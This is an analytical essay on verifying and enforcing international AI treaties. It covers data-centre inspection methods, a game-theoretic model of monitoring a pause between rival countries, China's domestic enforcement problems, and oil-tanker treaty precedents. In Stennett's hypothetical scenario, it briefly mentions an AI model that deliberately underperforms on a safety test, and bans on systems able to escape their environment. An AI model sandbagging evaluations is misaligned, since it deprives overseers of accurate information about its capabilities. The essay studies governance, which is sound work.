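Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival would cheat, and so sees little point in an agreement. If the rival then gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 50%, cooperation becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive inspection in case the old expectation was right. Vaynman calls this risking. She uses the term hedging for the response of a government that had been 90% sure of its rival's good faith before the same change of leader. That government would replace an informal understanding with a written agreement and add light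 monitoring, such as regular reports.

The 1987 missile treaty fits the risking pattern. American officials were still arguing that September over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had noted that President Reagan was in trouble at home after the Iran-Contra scandal and losses in the midterm elections.

The United States and China expect the worst of each other, so Vaynman's theory suggests that intrusive AI inspection will become easier to negotiate after either country changes leaders, even if nobody yet knows whether the new leader is friendlier. But the theory describes a tendency across many agreements and cannot predict whether one particular change will be enough. Uncertainty about a new leader also makes inspection more useful, but the secrets remain just as sensitive. Negotiators would still need an inspection method that exposes little, and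 it would help to have one ready before the leadership changes.

### What AI inspectors would need to see

Some checks on data centres need no cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A determined government might conceal 10,000 chips or even, with difficulty, 100,000.

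The 10-megawatt figure comes from one program that searched satellite images. It found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that researchers would be unable to trace about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner.

Whether this is good enough depends on what a treaty forbids. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set their strict limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The site would take about eight years to reach the highest limit but only three days to reach the lowest. Satellites could therefore help a lot in verifying a high cap but very little in verifying a low one.

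An American official wrote of nuclear plants in 1967 that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Data centres pose the same problem, even when they are visible. To find out whether a company is training a forbidden model, inspectors need to know what its chips are computing. The most direct evidence is the training record, which includes the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector can repeat parts of the run and check that the results match, but the same record would show a competitor how to build the model.

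The weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who copies them can run the finished model on suitable chips. Inspectors can check how much computing a training run used without taking the weights away, but they would need closer access to check how people were using a finished model. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, think the most promising way to monitor all uses of a model is to keep its weights at a few guarded and monitored locations. They also recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

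To check a limit on research, inspectors would have to track what scientists were working on as well as how chips were used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits and includes the loss of privacy among their drawbacks.

Several research groups are trying to build an equivalent of the missile sensor, a device that confirms compliance and reveals little else. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Equipment on the taps would compute a short fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data for a chosen period, check them against the fingerprint, and have them examined in a facility designed to keep them private. If the inspected country had altered the data,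 they would no longer match the fingerprint. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would help only at data centres that inspectors already knew about.

Other methods were less ready when researchers reviewed them. Confidential computing seals a calculation inside the chip, so that an outsider can confirm which program ran without seeing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that the versions then in use did not work across several AI chips, while a frontier training run needs hundreds or thousands. Zero-knowledge proofs establish mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) reported that they still required enormous extra computation in early 2025. If inspectors were needed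 soon, they would have to rely mainly on simpler tools, as Scher and Thiergart also conclude.

Governments must also be willing to pay for inspection. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) expected them to tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI ranked lower among their security concerns, but thought this might change as the dangers of AI became more pressing. AI has since risen to the top of the American and Chinese leaders' agenda, so the difference may already be smaller.

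### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan asks how much monitoring would protect a pause in frontier development between two rival countries. One country leads the other by six months. Both stop improving their models' capabilities but continue safety research. Either could break the agreement by advancing in secret.

Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
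|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these numbers from assumptions about survival and power. A country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control over AI at 4, and it expects half of that control if both countries pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each has a 90% chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half the control), so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs form a prisoners' dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

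Monitoring makes a secret advance riskier. If inspectors find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both fall back to the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable, because a country that went on waiting would get only 0.6. With no extra penalty and no false findings, the complying condition for p, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, is

p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

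A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats undetected gains only 0.7 over honesty, while one that inspectors catch loses 1.5. But a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Monitoring protects the parties by making cheating unattractive, and it would usually fail to stop a government that had misjudged its interests or valued victory more than Gan assumes.

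To turn this probability into an amount of monitoring, Gan supposes that findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. If the other country has w months in which a response would still work, the chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw), and deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a violation.

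The parties will also accept only a limited m. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and each unit of m reduces that gain by 27, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement is possible at first because it requires an m of only 0.0319. Even if both countries accepted the maximum, inspectors would have only a 49% chance of catching a follower in time.

The result is sensitive to the value of a successful breakout. If that value were 4 instead of 3.2, with all else equal, deterrence would require spending 0.0578 from the first day, slightly more than either country would pay.

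### Why the protection runs out

A follower that is six months behind catches up in 12 months because it learns so much from the leader. In Gan's calibration, 81% of its progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leading country. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

Neither country's models improve during an honest pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But both continue to install chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. The later a secret programme starts, the more chips it has and the less time it takes to reach the level at which the leader paused. This leaves the leader less time to respond, and inspectors have to find violations faster.

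| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from an open race, so both would rather end the agreement. Monitoring can sustain the agreement only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months and deterrence requires the highest monitoring cost that either country will accept.

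A treaty with a fixed standard for detection could therefore become unsafe without anyone breaking it. Suppose inspectors promise to find any violation within a year, and the follower starts to cheat at month 12 and catches up 8.61 months later. Inspectors who discover the programme in its tenth month have kept their promise but are too late. Gan suggests a standard that becomes stricter over time, or an earlier date for both countries to resume development. A cap on new chips would address the cause more directly, although it would cost the companies that make and use them.

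### What moves the date

Gan recalculated the last month in which an agreement could hold under different assumptions.

| Change from the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
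| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

The date for cheaper monitoring is close to the end of a planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a country that cheated would not have time to catch up before both countries resumed development, so the model no longer applies. Plan A, a proposed pause between the United States and China, would last five years.

Shared safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, if the follower matched the leader's safety work, the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause would fall by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has slightly less reason to cheat and will pay slightly more for monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

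A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Offering China advanced chips as a reward for joining would make membership more valuable, but it would also shorten the time the United States would have to respond to cheating, unless inspectors could keep track of the new chips. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start even between countries with equal computing power.

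### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs, including the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the risk of catastrophe, are all illustrative rather than estimated from evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, because the time to respond must shrink if secret programmes gain from growing computing power and nothing else changes.

Greater danger does not always make the agreement easier to keep. Gan's simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe in an open race at 80%, twice the figure used in the payoffs. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and monitoring could not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less dangerous, until the threat became believable after 6.1 months. The agreement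 could then hold only until month 10.4.

The model also treats a follower as successful once it passes the leader's frozen position. That makes sense if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance in a military crisis. But in Gan's calibration, the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule, so a breakout by the follower would achieve nothing if only the final winner mattered. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. If that time shrank as well, the last possible date could move forward to month 12.4.

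Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the harm from exposed secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. They ignore the money because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming or war. A treaty would have to cover both the money and the harm. In Gan's example, an agreement can start only if the burden on a country from each unit of monitoring is no more than 47. Money accounts for 27 of that, so there would be no agreement if lost secrets added more than 20. Adding the two may understate the problem, because secrets that help a rival could also make the rival more eager to break out.

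Monitoring might also become more expensive during a pause, whereas Gan assumes its cost stays constant. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms and chips to let developers build dangerous systems in smaller facilities, which are harder to find. They argue that governments could limit this by tracking every new AI chip from the factory, since few companies make the essential parts. Inspectors would then only have to search for chips hidden before the treaty began. False accusations, which Gan also leaves out, would make honest countries less willing to join.

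Affordable monitoring makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because the two countries still face something like a stag hunt. At the start of the pause, with the least monitoring that deters cheating, a country whose rival advanced in secret would get an average payoff of 0.73 by staying honest and 1.0 by racing, before subtracting the cost of monitoring from both. Mutual racing therefore remains a stable equilibrium even under the treaty.

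## How a treaty is carried out inside a country: the case of China

A government that signs an AI treaty depends on other people to carry it out. Legislators must pass a law, a ministry must write detailed rules, officials must visit data centres, and companies must change what they build. Any of these people may lose money or a promotion by doing so. On 6 November 2026, China's legislature ratified the agreement that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Ratification took one vote, but a limit on frontier models would need the cooperation of many officials and companies for as long as the treaty lasted.

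Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone given a task (the agent) has different incentives from the one who gave it (the principal). Suppose the central government tells a provincial official to inspect a local AI company. The official gains 5 from shielding the company, because it brings investment to the province, but loses 20 if caught. The official is better off shielding it if the chance of being caught is below 25%. A country could therefore break a treaty that its leaders wanted to keep, and foreign governments would struggle to tell this from deliberate cheating.

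In 2025, Stennett red-teamed ControlAI's plan, searching it for problems of this kind in China. The work was an entry in a short research contest and relies on cases from other Chinese industries.

### What *A Narrow Path* asks of each country

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. In Phase 2, scientists would work on powerful AI that people can control. Stennett examined only Phase 0 and described it as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Developers could still build weaker ones with a licence.

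In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a summary for governments, ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model | A plan to reduce risks, including a way to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second | Tracking chips and checking who the customers are |
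| Application | Developers that build on a licensed model | Automatic approval unless the model becomes significantly more capable |

The compute licence would apply at a much smaller scale than the training licence. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, but at 40% of their rated speed they would need about eight years to train a model at the 10²⁵ limit. Regulators would have to license many modest data centres in provincial cities as well as the giant ones.

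Whatever a model's size, ControlAI would also ban superintelligent systems, systems without a sound argument that they are safe, systems that can escape their assigned environment, and AI that improves other AI. A regulator could revoke licences, delete systems, and seek criminal charges.

The last ban would hurt developers most. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) argues that laboratories would have "extraordinary incentives" to push against it because it restricts their basic work. It also argues that nobody could draw a clear line between major and minor help from an AI coding tool. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, its drafters replied that the ban covers only systems produced by mathematical optimisation, not ordinary software. A reader pointed out that this definition includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The ban would hurt developers more now than it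 would have then, because they do more of their research with AI.

### Regulators and the Party

The regulators ControlAI proposes would need to refuse a licence even when ministers wanted the model built. In *Local detours on a narrow path*, Stennett argues that China's political system does not allow this independence. In Stennett's scenario, the regulator first follows the treaty, then gives way to pressure from officials and companies. It overlooks an under-reported training run, then a model that deliberately did badly in a safety test. Eventually a laboratory is close to superintelligence, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping to hide it.

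One of Stennett's two examples is China's attempt to create an independent electricity regulator. The State Electricity Regulatory Commission opened in 2003, but the state planning agency kept control of prices, and in 2013 the government merged the commission into its energy administration. The other is Ant Group, a financial technology company controlled by Jack Ma. In November 2020 the authorities stopped its share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma had recently publicly criticised China's financial regulation.

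Stennett treats both the electricity case and the Ant case as regulatory capture. The electricity case fits, since powerful state bodies kept the regulator weak. The Ant case does not fit Stigler's version, in which a regulator comes to serve an industry, because the authorities blocked one of the richest companies in China. They had a legitimate reason to worry, since Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while banks carried most of the risk. Chinese regulators can be strong or weak depending on whether the leadership supports them, so a treaty would depend on the leadership's continued interest in it.

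AI regulation has the same dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, shares its staff and offices with a Communist Party commission. A 2025 report on AI safety in China, which Stennett cites, describes enforcement by both the regulator and the science ministry as "selective and uneven", with bursts of activity that follow political priorities.

### The nuclear precedent

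Stennett proposes requiring competence and openness to outside checks rather than independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry. The country's nuclear safety regulator and its atomic energy authority both sit inside ministries, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit Chinese plants. In 2016 an IAEA review team judged the safety regulator effective, so a regulator in China can evidently do good technical work without being independent.

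The inspections are a weaker precedent than they appear. China is one of the five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so its agreement with the IAEA is voluntary. China decides which civil plants to offer for inspection, and the agency chooses a few of them. The inspections do not limit China's weapons, and China has greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal while they have continued. It also stopped publishing the size of its stock of civil plutonium, which could be used in bombs, after reporting the figure for the end of 2016.

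Nuclear companies also had unusually strong incentives to support safety. An accident at one plant could stop the whole industry, as Chinese companies learned in 2011 when the government suspended approvals for new reactors after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. A company that builds a forbidden AI system, by contrast, may expect a large advantage before anything goes wrong. The nuclear case supports Stennett's view that a ministry can host a capable regulator, but it provides little evidence about whether China would admit inspectors to its most valuable laboratories.

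### Local officials and the pollution figures

Much of the daily enforcement in China falls to local governments, whose leaders gain promotion partly by attracting investment and raising growth. Stennett describes how local governments in Hebei and Shandong, two heavily industrial provinces, protected their factories from the national plan to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017. They under-reported emissions, disabled air monitors and delayed enforcement. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams, starting with Hebei at the beginning of 2016.

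Research elsewhere in China supports the general pattern. The economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang examined reports from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010, when a day counted towards a city's clean-air target if its pollution index was 100 or lower. About half the cities reported suspiciously many days with an index at or just below 100.

Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied what happened when the central government replaced local reporting with automatic monitors. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The older figures had been too low, since the air itself had not become dirtier. But local officials can still interfere with automatic monitors if they can reach them. In 2018 a court convicted 16 people of interfering with monitors in the city of Linfen about 100 times in a year.

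Local officials follow central orders, but they respond most to what the central government measures. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang compared polluting factories just upstream of water-quality monitors with similar factories just downstream, whose waste the monitors could not detect. The upstream factories had cut their pollution far more, and their productivity was at least 24% lower as a result. The gap appeared only after the government tied officials' promotions to the readings. If a treaty judged provinces by the number of large data centres they declared, local officials might pay little attention to small ones.

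Sending inspectors from the capital helps, but the effect may not last. Valerie Karplus and Mengying Wu found that sulphur pollution from coal power plants fell while central inspectors were in the area and mostly rose back once the inspectors left.

AI gives local leaders similar reasons to protect companies. Stennett points to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that is a source of pride for Anhui province, and to the cloud computing centres in Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces. A favoured company might get advance notice of an inspection or help with its safety paperwork. This could happen in more places under the compute licence, which applies to data centres with as few as about 100 chips.

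To fix this, Stennett suggests offering local governments equipment, training and standard procedures, which would give the treaty organisation a reason to be present without accusing anyone of cheating. This might help with officials who lack the skill to enforce the rules, but those who benefit from weak enforcement would take the equipment and still not enforce the rules properly. The pollution studies support a firmer remedy, in which measurements go straight to the central government, with unannounced visits to check that the equipment is working. Foreign inspectors would need to receive the same data, because otherwise Beijing could alter the figures itself.

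### Companies and the compute threshold

Even a capable and honest regulator would depend on what companies told it. Stennett argues that Chinese technology companies have often evaded rules because competition is fierce, profit margins are thin, and courts are less predictable than in the West. In 2023, for example, outside security researchers found that versions of the shopping company Pinduoduo's app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps. The company's own oversight bodies had not stopped the practice.

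The example shows only that one large company broke the rules when doing so was profitable. Judging whether Chinese companies are worse than others would require cases from several countries. Pinduoduo had millions of customers, so independent researchers could analyze its app, but a secret training run would leave outsiders with much less to examine.

In Stennett's scenario for AI, a laboratory keeps each declared project below the licensing threshold and later combines the results into a much more capable system. Its internal committees approve the paperwork, and the regulator never notices. Some companies would not need to evade a threshold, because their models already fall below it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then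 by six, a standard estimate of training computation, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of ControlAI's threshold. The figure for Kimi K2, another strong Chinese model, is about 3 × 10²⁴. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by using more computation when it answers a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

Stennett recommends saving copies of models during training, checking training logs against declared computer use, and building security features into chips. These measures all depend on Chinese data-centre operators and on chip makers such as Huawei. Party committees inside companies could also watch for violations if the leadership told them to. Stennett cites studies that associate Party involvement with greater openness in food-safety regulation and better corporate governance. But these associations don't establish that the Party caused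 the improvements, and the committees could also help conceal violations that Beijing wants.

### Chip self-sufficiency and the national interest

Stennett's last objection is that the national government itself might sign a treaty sincerely and later find that it no longer benefits. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, so it has reason to protect its access to foreign markets. As its own chip industry improves, other countries have less to withhold.

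The condition for compliance in the two-state deal shows how large this effect is. As before, suppose that successful cheating is worth 10, mutual compliance 6 and no deal 2, and that there are no false accusations. The penalty for cheating is losing access to foreign chips.

| China's position | Value of successful cheating | Cost of losing foreign chips | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on foreign chips | 10 | 8 | 25% |
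| Partly self-sufficient | 10 | 4 | 33% |
| Self-sufficient | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Self-sufficient and better able to exploit a lead | 12 | 0 | 60% |

With these invented numbers, an inspection system that was good enough when China signed would be far too weak once China could supply itself. Gan found that monitoring must improve during a pause because secret programmes become faster. In this example, monitoring must improve even if secret programmes don't become faster, because the penalty for cheating shrinks.

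The threat to withhold chips only works if China is receiving them. Forkast, a trade news site, put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero by May 2026, which is consistent with Bessent's remarks in November about the few orders for H200 chips. This doesn't mean China is self-sufficient, since Huawei still makes a tiny fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. But a treaty would have to restore a trade that China valued before the United States could threaten to end it, and the extra chips could also speed up a secret programme.

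An article in Lawfare argues that American export controls strengthen the Chinese government's hold over the country's AI companies, because firms short of computing power have more reason to follow official priorities in return for resources. If so, the government could more easily make these companies obey a treaty it supported, but it could also more easily recruit them for a secret programme.

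Stennett compares the risk with North Korea, which stayed in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty until it could develop weapons. The record is worse for treaty designers than this summary implies, because early detection did not stop North Korea. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations in 1992, 11 years before it announced its final withdrawal and 14 years before its first nuclear test. Other governments had time to respond, but they never found a combination of threats and rewards that worked for long. Unlike China, North Korea was small and isolated, with little trade to lose.

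Stennett's penalties and rewards would apply from the start, and the rewards would include chips, prestige and a share of the profits from safe AI. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson, 2025), another entry in the same contest, also concluded that states need more incentives to sign. Its argument does not rely on anything peculiar to China, which suggests that the lack of incentives is partly a problem with the plan itself.

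### How quickly central orders can work

Central control might help a treaty as well as endanger it. Between 2013 and 2017, fine-particle pollution around Beijing fell by nearly 40%, against an official target of 25%. By then the central government was collecting the readings itself, and independent scientists attributed most of the national improvement to pollution controls. Local officials had evaded the plan, but the central government got most of what it wanted once it made cutting pollution a priority.

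China's campaign against Bitcoin mining is a closer analogy, because it also involved warehouses full of specialised computers. In May 2021 the central government ordered a crackdown, and provinces that had welcomed the miners for their spending on electricity shut them down within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of worldwide mining fell from 44% to zero between May and July, then recovered to about 22% by September.

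Some of that rebound may have come from miners who had kept operating and hidden their location until they felt safer. Either way, a determined government shut down most of an industry in two months, but a large remainder continued in secret. The leadership could easily give up mining because it saw little use for it. It regards AI as essential to the economy and the armed forces, so officials would expect it to tolerate much more from an AI laboratory.

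### China's AI rules by late 2026

China's record on AI regulation is better evidence than its record on electricity or smog, and it has regulated AI extensively since Stennett wrote. In September 2025, a leading Chinese standards body published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that the framework showed growing concern about loss of control over AI and abuse of openly released models. Version 3.0 followed a year later and extended the guidance to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

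In May 2026 three central agencies issued China's first policy on AI agents (Geopolitechs, *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). The policy requires that users keep the final say over what an agent does. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models (Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also quotes Xi calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", though MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence and was looking for encouraging statements. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. That view gives them a reason to write rules for AI and perhaps also a reason to keep building it.

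Enforcement has become stricter too. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Both belong to ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology companies, so size and connections do not guarantee protection. But labelling helps the Party control information, which it has always cared about. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) likewise links the stricter enforcement to labelling and to rules for particular industries. Enforcing labelling rules is different from ordering a national champion to stop training its best model, which the regulator has not yet had to do.

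Stennett's point about weak liability is also somewhat dated. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability for harms such as deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by chatbots (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). For software, a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider, although developers of more autonomous systems owe a greater duty of care (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). Such lawsuits may make companies more careful with their products, but they would do little about a secret training run, which has no victim to sue until something goes wrong.

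The most relevant rules do not exist yet. In early November a senior economic official said China was preparing laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies likely to come under them and gives no date. Standards for development would give China some of what it needs to carry out a treaty, particularly if they required companies to report large training runs. None of the measures so far limits how capable a Chinese model may be.

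### The same four questions in the United States

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because American courts would enforce it in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. The institute offers historical comparisons but no evidence about AI. Stennett takes nearly the opposite view, that the United States and the leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle. Stennett's four questions are a fair way to compare the two countries.

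An American AI regulator might not be very independent either. All three of the major bills in Congress would put it in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss at will. In February 2025 Trump also ordered agencies that Congress had designed to be independent to submit their major rules to the White House. The regulator might also depend on AI companies for money and expertise. ControlAI suggests funding it with fees from the companies it oversees, as happens with medicines. Under one proposed federal framework, a government centre would develop tests for dangerous capabilities together with the companies that have to pass them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

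The US federal government cannot order states to enforce federal law, so it would need its own inspectors. Many states compete for data centres with tax breaks, as Chinese provinces do. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has not, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes. An American state can openly be stricter than the national government, which would be much harder for a Chinese province.

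Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, says that each of the three leading American developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. No law required those commitments to be adequate. California's AI law carries penalties of up to $1 million, which is trivial for companies of their size. The United States does protect journalists and whistleblowers more strongly than China does, which makes a large secret project harder to hide.

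American interests can change with an election. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. A formal treaty is harder to join because it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but a president can still leave one, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. China's leadership changes less often, so its policy may be steadier, but outsiders have less warning when it shifts.

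The think tank's own comparison with the Soviet Union suggests that legal tradition is not the whole explanation. The Soviet government joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, but secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The same one-party state destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 missile treaty, with American inspectors checking.

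## Treaty terms that make compliance pay

The Soviet Union cheated on one arms treaty and complied with another, but the treaties covered different weapons in different decades, so their terms may not explain the difference. Oil tankers offer a better comparison. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell studied two rules in MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Both applied to the same tankers and governments in the same years. Nearly all owners obeyed the more expensive rule, though many crews broke the other.

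### Two rules for oil tankers

After a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil clings to its tanks. Crews used to fill some of the empty tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others, and pump the oily water into the sea. By the 1970s tankers were releasing about a million tons of oil a year this way.

One rule limited these discharges to one fifteen-thousandth of a tanker's cargo capacity on a voyage without cargo, and banned any that left visible oil near coasts. Crews could meet the limit without new equipment by letting the oil float to the top of a tank, draining the water from below, and loading the next cargo on top of what remained. The other rule required large tankers built after 1979 to have separate tanks for ballast water, and those built after 1982 to also have machines that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older tankers needed one or the other.

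The industry preferred the discharge limits. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, as Mitchell (1995) explains in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. The tanks brought owners no economic benefit, whereas careful handling of the waste oil could save them $17,000 a voyage. Most shipping nations objected to the rule requiring the tanks and accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

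In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2006) checked the equipment on large tankers in service at the end of 1991. Of those built before 1980, 94% had the equipment the treaty required, as did 98% of those built from 1980 to 1982 and 98% of newer ones.

The evidence on discharges is weaker. In surveys from the 1970s, before the limit took legal effect, oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the limit and independent tankers about 30 times. Later studies by the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half of all tankers were breaking the limit in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989. The size of the compliance gap between the two rules is therefore uncertain, but compliance with the equipment rule was clearly higher, even though one analyst had predicted in 1978 that the rule's cost would make compliance "negligible".

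Missing equipment was easy to notice because the shipyard, the insurer and the classification society, which certifies ships for insurers, would all know about it before the tanker sailed. Discharges happened at sea, where a patrol that found a slick often could not tell which ship had left it. A tanker making ten trips a year for 30 years could break the discharge limit 300 times but the equipment rule only once.

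Inspectors at oil-loading ports could have caught some polluters, because a tanker that arrived with completely clean tanks must have dumped its waste. But these ports were in oil-exporting countries, which cared less about pollution and feared losing business to neighbours that did not inspect. Mitchell found no record of any prosecution under the total limit.

Punishment was also weak. On the high seas, only the country where a ship was registered could prosecute an illegal discharge, and a strict country risked losing registration fees to a lenient one. Coastal countries had more reason to punish polluters but often lacked the authority. In their own waters, they convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected between 1983 and 1990, and average fines never exceeded $7,000. If patrols had detected one discharge in ten, the expected fine per discharge would have been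 at most about $230.

Under the equipment rule, any port could detain an illegal tanker, and detention cost the owner several thousand dollars a day. John Foxwell of Shell also told Mitchell that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance". In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports. They checked for the equipment, although some had voted against requiring separate ballast tanks. Governments rarely had to detain a ship, because an owner could hardly buy an illegal tanker.

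Owners who bought the equipment could also see that their competitors had bought it, which reassured them that complying would not put them at a disadvantage. Players in a stag hunt need the same assurance. The discharge limit did not provide it, because an owner who kept to the limit could assume that competitors were ignoring it.

Some owners would have bought the washing machines without a treaty, because the machines saved oil. Among older tankers, whose owners could choose, 89% had washing machines and only 36% had separate ballast tanks. The ballast tanks on newer ships are therefore better evidence that the treaty changed behaviour. American threats got the rule into the treaty but cannot explain why nearly every owner obeyed it. The United States built fewer than 5% of new tankers and took less than 20% of the world's oil imports, so owners could have equipped only the ships they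 sent there.

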